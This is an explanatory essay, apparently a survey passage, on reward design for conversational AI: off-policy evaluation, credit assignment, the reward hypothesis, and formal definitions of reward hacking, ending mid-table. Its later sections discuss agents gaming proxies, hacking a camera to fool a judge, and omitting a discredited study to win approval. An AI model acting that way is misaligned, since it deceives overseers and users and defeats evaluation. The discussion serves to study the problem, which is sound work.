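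It also matters whether the comparison uses information that became known only later. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) illustrates this with a player deciding whether to shoot at goal. The goalkeeper is equally likely to be fit or unfit, and the player is certain to score if the goalkeeper is unfit but has no chance otherwise. Before the decision, a shot is worth 1/2. If the goalkeeper later turns out to have been unfit, a shot would certainly have scored, so its value in hindsight is 1. The value of 1/2 is fairer for judging the player's decision, while the value in hindsight measures what the player actually lost by not shooting.

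### Estimating a new policy from old conversations

A company may want to know how a new policy would perform before letting it talk to users, when all it has is logs of the old one. *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021), a survey of chat programs that recommend products, treats this as another counterfactual question: what would have happened if the company had used the new policy instead? Importance weighting estimates the answer by counting some logged actions more heavily than others. The weight of an action is

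$$w = \frac{\text{probability of the action under the new policy}}{\text{probability of the action under the old policy}}$$

Suppose the old assistant asked a clarifying question 20% of the time and answered immediately the other 80%. The new one asks 60% of the time. Each logged question then gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and each immediate answer a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If the log has 1,000 replies, and users gave the 200 questions an average rating of 4 and the 800 immediate answers an average of 3, the old policy's average was 3.2. The estimate for the new one is

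$$\frac{200 \times 3 \times 4 + 800 \times 0.5 \times 3}{1000} = 3.6$$

The method requires the old policy to have tried everything the new one does, because weighting cannot account for replies missing from the log. It also requires the old policy's probabilities, which are often unknown in practice, as *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) points out. Many methods that don't use these probabilities could not handle conversations of varying length.

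Long conversations cause a worse problem because the weights of the turns multiply. A ten-turn conversation in which the old assistant asked a question every time gets a weight of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$, and one with no questions gets about 0.001. The estimate then depends on a few rare conversations, which the log may not contain. Dividing the number of conversations by the average squared weight gives roughly the number of equally weighted conversations the log is equivalent to. In this example, the average squared weight for one turn is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 2. If the assistant chooses independently at each turn, the average squared weight doubles with every turn.

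| Turns per conversation | Average squared weight | What 1,000 conversations are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 500 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 |

Researchers call this exponential growth "the curse of horizon". *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) proposes reducing it by leaving out of the product any situations where the choice of action makes a negligible difference.

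The example has only two types of reply, but a language model chooses among thousands of tokens at each step, so even a single reply can have an unusable weight. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compares a model's policies on its first and second turns at competition mathematics problems. The logarithm of the weight averaged 0.13 per token but 142 for a whole solution, which corresponds to a weight with 62 digits.

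*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes a system that learned from logged dialogues using weights with "very high, possibly infinite, variance". The system's developers adjusted only one layer of the network to reduce the risk of fitting chance patterns in the data.

A more recent application, *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), has narrower aims. It evaluates only the coach's choice of tool and style, treats each turn separately, and makes no claim about long-term value. The researchers capped the weights at 50. A cap makes the estimate steadier but biases it, because a turn that should count 200 times counts only 50. No more than 0.29% of the weights reached the cap. Users had rated 80% of the turns, and the researchers corrected for some turns being more likely to get a rating than others.

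The new policy can talk to simulated users directly, so the estimate needs no weights and is less noisy. But according to the 2021 survey, simulated users may have different preferences from real users, which would make the estimate more biased.

### Scoring outcomes and scoring steps

If a score depends only on how a conversation ends, nobody has to decide in advance what a good turn looks like. But every turn then gets the same credit, so a tactless remark in a successful conversation gets as much as the reply that made up for it. Dividing credit for a result among the actions that led to it is called credit assignment.

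One approach divides the credit among an agent's actions after the task is finished. *RELACE* (2026), a method for language agents that carry out long tasks, calculates how likely the model was to take each of its actions, first with only the information it had at the time and then with the final outcome added. The action and the frozen model are the same in both calculations, so any change in probability comes from adding the outcome. If an action's probability rises from 20% to 40% when the successful outcome is added, this suggests that the action was connected with the success, but doesn't prove it, since the model may be wrong about what caused what.

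Another approach is to score each step as it happens, but designers tend to judge steps one at a time, while the algorithm maximises the sum of their scores. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) documented this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, when they asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to write rewards for a simple game. In the game, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as few of its 200 steps hungry as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with 10% probability at each step.

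Most participants (83%) ranked the four possible states from best to worst and gave them numbers to match. One of them chose 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. An agent trained with these numbers as its reward learns to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks reasonable.

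By a rough calculation, if the food is nine moves from the water, the agent can earn more by staying to drink than by going to eat. On a lucky trip, it earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way there, about 10 for ten meals before it becomes thirsty again, and about −9 on the way back, for a total of about 3.7 over 28 steps. Drinking for 28 steps earns up to 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. Most trips aren't lucky, because the chance of covering nine moves without becoming thirsty is only $0.9^9$, or 39%.

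Fifty-three percent of the participants submitted rewards that failed to encode the task. When the food was in the corner next to the water, 83% of the rewards produced the right behaviour, but only 47% did when it was in the opposite corner. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and then submitted a reward with +0.5 for that state. The study covered only one game, but a very simple one, in which a score of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked.

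Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, found that non-experts specified behaviour better than expected. Participants watched a video of a robot, a set of blocks or a self-driving car and then tried to specify the behaviour they had seen, once as a goal and once as a reward. For the goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end, and for the reward, they assigned points. The researchers had expected goals to be easier.

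| Version of the task | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main study, 15 people | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that highlighted changing facts, 5 people | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts only, not actions, 15 people | 67% | 67% |

In the main study, people often included conditions in their goals that were true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", which made the goal impossible to achieve. Clearer videos removed most of the difference. In a separate test, 15 other people correctly predicted behaviour from a given specification 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards. Participants still preferred goals, and writing rewards took them nearly twice as long.

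These results are consistent with the earlier ones. The robot tasks involved only six or seven facts and no chance events. The agents also could not get stuck in loops, which ruled out the mistake many of the experts made, letting an agent collect a small reward forever. The results suggest that ordinary people can express a simple preference in points, but they are not evidence that people can foresee what an agent will do to earn those points.

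A step score can avoid the loop problem by rewarding changes in progress instead of states. For example, an agent that moves from ten steps away from the goal to eight earns 2, and loses 2 if it moves back. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, so standing still or going in circles earns nothing.

Another argument for scoring single steps is safety. *MONA*, a proposal for training agents on approval of individual steps, points out that a single action gives an agent few opportunities to tamper with its evaluation. An agent rewarded for the final outcome can use early actions to reach situations that no human has experienced, where its later actions are hard to judge. However, scoring single steps requires the overseer to recognise a good step before its results are in, a kind of foresight that Booth's participants often lacked.

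### Measuring one turn with a simulated partner

Two systems from 2026 try to measure the effect of a single reply in an emotional support conversation. In both, a language model plays the person in distress, and the system keeps a numerical record of that person's state. The two systems differ mainly in what they compare a reply with.

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) represents what the user still needs as a point with three coordinates, one each for the need to be understood, comforted and encouraged to act. At the origin, all the needs have been met. After each reply, an AI judge estimates how far the reply moved the point. The remaining distance to the origin, $\sqrt{x^2 + y^2 + z^2}$, is a poor score for a reply because it mostly reflects earlier turns.

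Suppose one conversation has gone well and the user is at distance 10 when a clumsy reply moves them back to 11. In another, the user is at distance 20 and an excellent reply brings them to 16. Scoring by the remaining distance would rank the clumsy reply higher. MICA instead scores how much each reply reduces the distance, which gives −1 for the clumsy reply and +4 for the excellent one.

The immediate change misses delayed effects, such as a question whose benefit appears three turns later. MICA therefore also calculates the return from each turn onwards, with a discount factor of 0.95. Ideally, it would compare several replies to the same situation, but conversations diverge after the first reply, and trying four replies at every turn of a 15-turn conversation would produce more than a billion conversations. Instead, MICA runs four conversations from the same starting point. To score turn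 7, for example, it compares the return with the returns at turn 7 in the other conversations, compares the immediate change with those at all turns in all four, and averages the two results. This requires far less computation, but the comparison is imperfect because the four users may be in quite different states by turn 7.

The researchers trained four of Alibaba's open Qwen models this way and tested them on EMPA, a set of 30 support conversations in which a different model plays the user and judges. They mainly compared the method with GRPO, which used the same turn-by-turn scores but added them up and gave every turn in a conversation the same credit.

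| Model | Before training | GRPO | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

A further experiment on Qwen3-8B tested the distance argument directly. When the algorithm compared replies from all turns together, using the remaining distance gave a score of 18.2, while using the change in distance gave 38.5. When it compared replies only within the same turn, the scores were closer, at 31.5 and 34.0 respectively. That makes sense because users at the same turn have had equally long conversations, so the history accounts for less of the difference between them.

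The gains were much smaller on tests that did not share EMPA's way of scoring empathy. On EQ-Bench, another test of emotional intelligence, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 1.3 points higher after training. Using a different AI judge during training changed the EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points, so the method does not depend on one judge's quirks. But different language models can give similar scores and still be wrong about people. Conversations also grew from about 27 turns to 32 as the researchers put more weight on the long-term return. They regard this as a sign of sustained support, though a longer conversation is not necessarily better.

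*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares different replies to the same moment in a conversation, which MICA avoids. The simulated user has an explicit hidden state, with numbers for mood and agitation and a written description of how the person understands the problem and plans to deal with it. The assistant writes four replies, and the simulator returns to the stored state for each one and continues the conversation for a few turns. A reply's score is the user's improvement over those turns, and the baseline is the average of the four scores. This makes GRPO usable in the middle of a conversation, which isn't possible with real users because they can't be returned to an earlier state.

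The method tracks emotional relief and clearer thinking separately, and weights them by what the user currently needs. Someone who is very agitated needs comfort more than advice. If the weights are 0.8 for emotion and 0.2 for thinking, a reply that improves emotion by 6 and thinking by 2 scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. If one improves and the other gets worse, the method weights them equally. A reply that changes emotion by +6 and thinking by −4 then scores 1 instead of 4, so the harm counts for more, although the benefit can still outweigh it.

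The researchers tried playing the conversation forward for one, two and three turns, and two worked best. They think one turn misses delayed effects and three add too much noise from later replies. The average of the two user scores was 79.1 with the full method. It fell to 75.4 when they scored only the change to the next turn, and to 74.5 when they used fixed weights. RLVER, an earlier method that gives a whole conversation one emotional score, reached 66.9, and the original Qwen2.5-7B model scored 58.9.

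Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on replies that another model had rewritten with access to the user's hidden needs. That step alone raised the score to 73.5, about 15 of the 20 points gained, so not all of the improvement comes from better measurement. The experiments with simpler scores are better evidence for the measuring method than the comparison with RLVER.

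The length of the test also affected the ranking. When the researchers allowed 15 turns instead of 10, their model rose from fifth to second of 18 on clearer thinking, apparently because it tends to calm users before helping them think.

| Choice | MICA | Need-aware method |
|---|---|---|
| Effects recorded | Three unmet needs | Emotional state and thinking |
| Horizon | Immediate change and rest of the conversation | Two turns |
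| Comparison | Other conversations | Other replies to the same moment |

The need-aware method has the cleaner baseline, but its measurements depend on how well its simulator imitates real users. Four college students rated 100 of the simulator's steps and found them generally reasonable, where "reasonable" meant a score of at least 3 out of 5. These ratings show that the steps are plausible, but not that a particular person would have reacted that way. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator only approximates real users.

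### What the judge can observe

Inside a simulator, the program can read the user's state directly. Outside one, a judge sees only a record of the consequences, such as a transcript, a rating or a camera image. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this difficulty when discussing what he called reward engineering. An agent acts, and someone evaluates the record and gives a reward between 0 and 1. The problem is to choose rewards so that the agent gets the most reward by making good decisions.

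Christiano argued that even an evaluator smarter than the agent might not be able to judge the agent's actions reliably. Suppose an agent is asked to draw an original picture but copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent needed to look at only one picture, but the evaluator might have to check every existing picture to rule out copying. The evaluator needs to know more than the agent about whether the action is good, but the agent has information about how it chose the action that the evaluator lacks.

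The judge could ask the agent for an explanation, or inspect the computation that produced the action. But training on the judge's score gives the agent an incentive to leave out anything that would lower it. A separate reward for helpful explanations would conflict with the judge's score. If the agent had copied a picture, for example, the most helpful explanation would disclose the copying, which would lower the score.

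Scoring an action over a longer period leaves the same problem, because later evidence is also a record that can be falsified. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the example of a camera watching a diamond. The images are identical whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show it still in place, so any score that depends only on the images must be the same in both cases. If hacking the camera is easier than protecting the diamond, an agent that maximises the score has a reason to hack the camera.

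The same thing can happen in a conversation without any hacking. An assistant may recommend a treatment based on a study that its own search showed to be discredited. If the reply leaves that out, the user thanks the assistant, and the transcript looks just like one in which the study was sound. A judge could refuse credit for any action it does not fully understand, but the agent would then get no credit for actions that work for reasons too complicated for the judge to follow.

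## Whether a goal can be written as a single number

Even a judge who could observe every consequence of an assistant's replies would have to turn them all into one number, and some goals may not be expressible that way. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be ...". A scalar is a single number, so on this view, pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected return for some choice of rewards.

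A goal can be written as a single number if it is one particular behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a designer can give +1 whenever the agent does what that behaviour requires and −1 otherwise. But the designer must then already know the right action in every situation, such as the right reply to every message in a conversation, and would have little use for a score. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore set a stricter requirement. They want the rewards to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones, because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy.

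### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is everything the agent observed and did. Because chance is usually involved, the preferences also have to cover gambles, such as a 70% chance of one conversation and a 30% chance of another. The researchers prove that suitable rewards exist exactly when the preferences meet five conditions. Four of these come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on rational choice in the 1940s:

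- Completeness: given any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent. Someone choosing between a job abroad and a job near an elderly parent may break this condition. They can't rank the jobs, but they aren't indifferent either, because an extra $500 a year for the job abroad wouldn't settle it.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A shopper breaks this by finding each phone worth $30 more than the model below it, but preferring the cheapest phone to the most expensive.
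- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first one with a 75% chance of getting nothing added to both sides.
- Continuity: if B is between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A parent breaks this by refusing any risk to a child's life, however small, for the sake of a day at the beach.

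Under the fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by some number $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step. A step can therefore shrink or remove a preference between two futures, but not reverse it. Someone who usually prefers curry to pizza, but wants pizza for dinner after having curry for lunch, breaks this condition.

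If all five conditions hold, the value $u$ of a history that starts with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step. This is the usual formula for the return, except that the discount factor can change from step to step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth condition to a single fixed discount. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of their theorem in Lean.

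The first four conditions let a designer define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step changes the value of the history so far. This reward may depend on everything that happened earlier. Adding the fifth condition allows a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

Even then, an individual reward, such as 7, has meaning only through the preferences it helps to represent, as Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. Doubling every reward would leave all those preferences unchanged.

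People break these conditions, but Bowling and colleagues answer that how people behave is separate from what their goals are. This is reasonable for the phone shopper, who would probably admit to a mistake. It is less convincing for the person who wants pizza after curry, since wanting variety is not irrational. Wanting consistency is not irrational either, and it also breaks the fifth condition.

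### When an early step changes the value of later ones

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assume that the past never changes which of two futures is better, a condition they call memorylessness. They prove that representing such preferences takes two numbers per step, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Using a plain sum of rewards, with no multiplier, requires a stronger condition called additivity.

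Suppose an assistant opens a conversation in a friendly or brusque way and then gives good or poor advice. After a brusque opening, the user takes in only half as much, so the advice is worth half as much.

| Opening | Good advice | Poor advice |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 10 | 4 |
| Brusque | 5 | 2 |

Good advice is better than poor advice after either opening, so these preferences are memoryless. A coin toss between friendly with good advice and brusque with poor advice is worth (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 on average. A coin toss between friendly with poor advice and brusque with good advice is worth (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5. Both coin tosses include each opening and each kind of advice half the time, so they would be worth the same if the score were one number for the opening plus one for the advice. A multiplier of 0.5 on the brusque opening, which halves the effect of the advice that follows, accounts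 for the difference.

In Bowling and colleagues' formula, $\gamma(t)$ already acts as this multiplier, provided the multiplier is no greater than 1. But a positive multiplier can only strengthen or weaken a preference between two futures. It cannot reverse the preference, so it cannot make an agent prefer one future after a formal reply and the other after an informal reply.

### A goal that no Markov reward can express

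*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows the limit with a very small example. In an everyday version, a company's assistant answers messages from customers and suppliers. The company doesn't mind whether the assistant is formal or informal, as long as it uses the same tone with both groups. The assistant's replies don't affect who writes next.

There are four policies that always treat a given group the same way. FF is formal with both groups, II is informal with both, FI is formal with customers and informal with suppliers, and IF is the reverse. The company wants FF and II to score higher than FI and IF.

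Let $c$ be the expected number of customer messages, with later messages discounted in the usual way, and let $s$ be the same for suppliers. Because the replies don't affect who writes next, $c$ and $s$ are the same for all four policies. Let $C_F$ and $C_I$ be the rewards for a formal and an informal reply to a customer, and $S_F$ and $S_I$ the rewards for replies to a supplier. The expected returns are

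$$V(FF) = c\,C_F + s\,S_F \qquad V(II) = c\,C_I + s\,S_I$$

$$V(FI) = c\,C_F + s\,S_I \qquad V(IF) = c\,C_I + s\,S_F$$

Adding up each pair gives the same four terms:

$$V(FF) + V(II) = V(FI) + V(IF)$$

If both consistent policies scored higher than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. If the two consistent policies tied for the best score, the mixed ones would have to match it, and all four would tie. So no reward based only on the sender and the reply can make the two consistent policies, and only those, the best.

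For example, let $c = s = 1$, with rewards of 3 for a formal reply to a customer, 2 for a formal reply to a supplier, and 1 for any informal reply. FF then scores 5 and II scores 2, while FI scores 4 and IF scores 3. Both pairs add up to 7, and both mixed policies beat II. Raising the reward for informal replies to customers would raise the scores of II and IF by the same amount, so II would still score lower than IF.

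The sums are equal only because the replies don't affect who writes next, but Abel and colleagues state that the goal still can't be expressed with any discount or any way for the situations to follow one another. This follows from a standard result that an agent can improve any policy that isn't the best by changing its action in one situation, without making the policy worse in any situation. If FF were best and II worse, one such change to II would produce a mixed policy at least as good as II.

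The same researchers generated random sets of acceptable policies for small problems, most of them with four situations and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward could express each set. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets could not be expressed, and the number rose when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also found an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists, though it needs a complete description of the environment and the task. Even when a suitable reward exists for each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

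### Letting the score see the past

The company can fix its assistant's reward by giving 1 point when a reply has the same style as the previous reply, and 0 otherwise. If customers and suppliers take turns writing, FF and II earn a point for every reply after the first, and FI and IF earn nothing. Researchers call a reward rule with this kind of small memory a reward machine. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs one for an ordering of four policies that some other ways of specifying goals cannot express.

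The agent's input must also include the style of the previous reply. Otherwise the same reply to the same message would earn 1 point on one occasion and 0 on another, with nothing in the input to explain the difference. Adding the previous style turns two situations into four, because each sender can write after a formal or an informal reply.

The number of patterns an agent must distinguish grows quickly with the amount of history that affects the score. If the score depended on the style of each of the last 20 replies, even two possible styles would give $2^{20}$, or about a million, patterns, and the agent would meet most of them rarely or never. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning, and Bowling and colleagues note that such rewards in general require complete memory. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision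 Processes* (2026) starts with preferences over full histories and then looks for a smaller state that can replace those histories.

This affects chat assistants less than it might seem, because a reward model that reads a whole conversation has the history and can reward a consistent tone within that conversation. But if the company scores each exchange with a customer or supplier separately, the same problem arises for consistency across conversations, however good the reward model is.

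### Whether warmth and honesty need an exchange rate

Memory doesn't help with the other conditions. Suppose a company wants its assistant to be both warm and honest. A single reward can weigh the two differently in different situations, for example by penalizing bluntness more at a funeral than in a business meeting. But in any given situation, some amount of extra warmth has to make up for a small loss of honesty.

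Many people would reject that and say that honesty comes first. Suppose one reply has a 1% chance of misleading the user and a warmth of 2, and another has a 1.1% chance and a warmth of 9. If honesty has strict priority, the first reply wins. A weighted score gives the same result only if the penalty for misleading the user is more than 7,000, because 0.001 × 7,000 = 7, the difference in warmth. A smaller difference in risk would need a larger penalty, and no finite penalty is large enough for every difference.

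Strict priority breaks continuity, just as the parent's refusal of any risk does. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on an older theorem by Melvin Hausner to show that an ordered list then replaces the single number, with later entries counting only when all the earlier ones tie. This is coherent, but two estimates of the risk of misleading someone will almost never tie exactly, so warmth would hardly ever affect the choice. If a designer wants warmth to matter, strict priority is probably the wrong rule.

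A threshold seems more practical: at least 95% of replies must be honest, and among assistants that meet this standard, the warmest is best. But this rule breaks independence. Consider three assistants:

| Assistant | Honest replies | Average warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5 |
| B | 90% | 8 |
| C | 100% | 2 |

A is better than B, because B fails the standard. Now suppose the company sends half its users to C and the other half to either A or B. Across all users, 97.5% of replies are honest and the average warmth is 3.5 if the company uses A, compared with 95% and 5 if it uses B. Both combinations meet the standard, so the company should now choose B. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, a Markov reward can replace several objectives only if the rule for combining them is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum. Strict priority and thresholds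 don't meet this condition, except in trivial cases.

They identify two other kinds of goal that Markov rewards usually cannot express. One is caution about the total reward, such as preferring a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0. The other depends on what could have happened, such as a requirement that the user always be able to change the subject. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* bases its claim on these same kinds of goal. Bowling and colleagues list the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, rather than calling it simply true or false. The mathematics is compatible, and the disagreement is mainly about whether a goal that breaks those conditions is reasonable. A limit on dishonesty seems reasonable enough to count against the hypothesis as Sutton worded it.

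In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) raise the more basic objection that some values may not be comparable at all. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's point that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Similarly, it is unclear what common measure could cover both a walk on the beach and breakfast, or happiness and justice. Completeness requires a ranking in every case, so a designer who writes down a reward has already ruled out incomparable values. The researchers don't propose abandoning rewards, but they want designers to know what they give up by using them and to consider other ways of describing goals.

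One reply is that an assistant still has to choose a response. If it softens a criticism, it gives up some candour for warmth, and enough of these choices would reveal how much candour it gives up for how much warmth. People also make trade-offs that they say they would refuse. A parent may say they would accept no risk to their child for a day at the beach, but still drive the child there despite the risk of a crash.

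This reply is right about the agent, since any trained assistant will end up treating warmth and honesty in some particular way, but it doesn't show that the trade-off existed before training. A person who cannot rank two jobs still takes one of them, and might have taken the other on a different day. Choices also don't prove that there is a rate between warmth and honesty, because the ±1 reward for copying a known behaviour fits any fixed set of choices without containing such a rate. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that there is usually more than one way to complete an incomplete set of preferences. A designer who uses a single number has to pick one of these ways, and should be able to defend it as a decision.

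### A number that nobody knows

None of these results rules out a good score for conversation. If one person's preferences over conversations meet all five conditions, a suitable reward exists, and we can find the values behind it. We give the best possible conversation a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. For any other conversation, we ask the person to imagine a gamble between the best and the worst, and to say what chance of the best would make the gamble exactly as good as that conversation. If the answer is 70%, the conversation is worth 0.7.

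Few people could say whether their answer was 70% or 60%, especially for advice whose effects will take weeks to appear, and there are too many possible conversations to ask about. Bowling and colleagues have an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward, but it takes the person's preferences as input, and the designer doesn't know them. A suitable number may therefore exist without anyone knowing it, even the person whose preferences it represents. Designers have to estimate it from limited evidence and deal with errors in the estimate and raters who disagree.

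## Imperfect scores and reward hacking

An estimated score will be wrong about some behaviours. The errors do little harm if the agent never behaves in those ways, but training favours whatever scores highest, so the agent may learn a behaviour whose score is too high. The result is reward hacking, in which the estimated score, or proxy, rises while the true objective falls. Researchers have two competing formal definitions of reward hacking, which lead to different views of how good a proxy has to be.

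### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could possibly make an agent worse. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

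$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It gives cleaning the attic the same score as cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring small differences in the rooms' values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the third room is worth 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the first two rooms, worth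 2.5 together, above cleaning the third.

Some proxies are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and a trivial one gives them all the same return, so it can't guide training. Designers would like a simpler score that misses some distinctions between policies but never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

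### Why a rich set of policies rules this out

Skalse and colleagues prove that such a proxy doesn't exist if the agent can choose from a rich enough set of policies. The proof depends on writing the expected return as

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the visit count, the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of each reward times its visit count, just as a shopping bill is the sum of each price times its quantity. It is linear in the visit counts, so the same change in them always changes the return by the same amount.

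Each reward therefore acts like a compass direction, and the return rises when the visit counts move that way. Suppose one person wants to go north and another north-east. A step west-north-west takes the first person closer to their goal and the second further from theirs. A step like this exists for any two different directions. So if the agent can adjust its visit counts slightly in every direction, some adjustment will raise the proxy return and lower the true one. The only exceptions are two rewards that point in the same direction, which makes them equivalent, and a reward with no direction, which is trivial.

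For example, suppose an assistant can write a good, a fair or a useless reply, with true values of 3, 2 and 0. The proxy scores them 1, 1 and 0, so it never scores a worse reply above a better one. But it can still give the worse of two assistants a higher average score. An assistant that always writes the fair reply has an average true value of 2 and an average proxy score of 1. One that writes the good reply 70% of the time and the useless one 30% of the time has a higher true value, 2.1, but a lower proxy score, 0.7.

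The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a region in which all the action probabilities can shift a little in any direction. The policies within any fixed margin of the best contain such a region, so the theorem still applies when bad policies are ignored. It also applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies. A language model samples its words from probabilities that training can shift, so the argument seems to apply to it too, although the proof covers only finite environments and Markov rewards.

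Skalse and colleagues conclude that if people's values as a whole are the true reward, a reward for a narrow task is a proxy for them. Such a proxy will be hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as those values do.

### A limited choice of policies

With finitely many policies, a proxy of the kind designers want usually exists. In the three-reply example, suppose the assistant must always write the good reply, always the fair one or always the useless one. The scores 1, 1 and 0 are then unhackable without being equivalent to the true values. The general proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of two policies. The two policies must tie before their order reverses, and the reward at that point is a suitable proxy.

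The 2022 version of this theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by adding that the visit counts must not all lie on one line, as they always do when there are only two policies. Suppose one policy always takes a good action, another always takes a useless one, and a third is a 50/50 mixture of the two. The mixture's return is always halfway between the others, so any non-trivial proxy ranks the three in either the right order or the reverse order.

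The finite case fits a company choosing among a few finished models better than it fits training. Even for that choice, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and constructing one this way requires knowing the true reward.

The same 2026 paper extends the impossibility result to simulators, which matters for training with simulated partners. Even if the reward is correct and the set of policies is rich enough, an imperfect simulator will rank some policies in the wrong order unless it ranks them all correctly or gives them all the same return. The paper also bounds how large these errors can be. Suppose each turn earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probability for any event on the next turn is never off by more than one percentage point. If the simulator and reality disagree about which of two policies is better, the gap in the simulator and the gap in reality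 can't both exceed 0.83, out of a possible return of 10, when the effective horizon is 10 turns. With a horizon of 100 turns, the limit is about 50 out of 100, which guarantees very little.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is a very strict test. A proxy fails if it ranks even two terrible policies in the wrong order by a tiny margin. The test also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which training is unlikely to find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. In an experiment they cite, Pan's group built proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to hacking in five. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to predict whether the policy it produces will be good, bad or catastrophic.

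### Comparing the result with ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that imperfect but reasonable proxies could meet. They start from a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator this might be typical human driving, and for a chat assistant it is the model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

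In one traffic example, the true objective is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, while the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

A small example shows how this can happen. An assistant has four possible replies to a message:

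| Reply | Base probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
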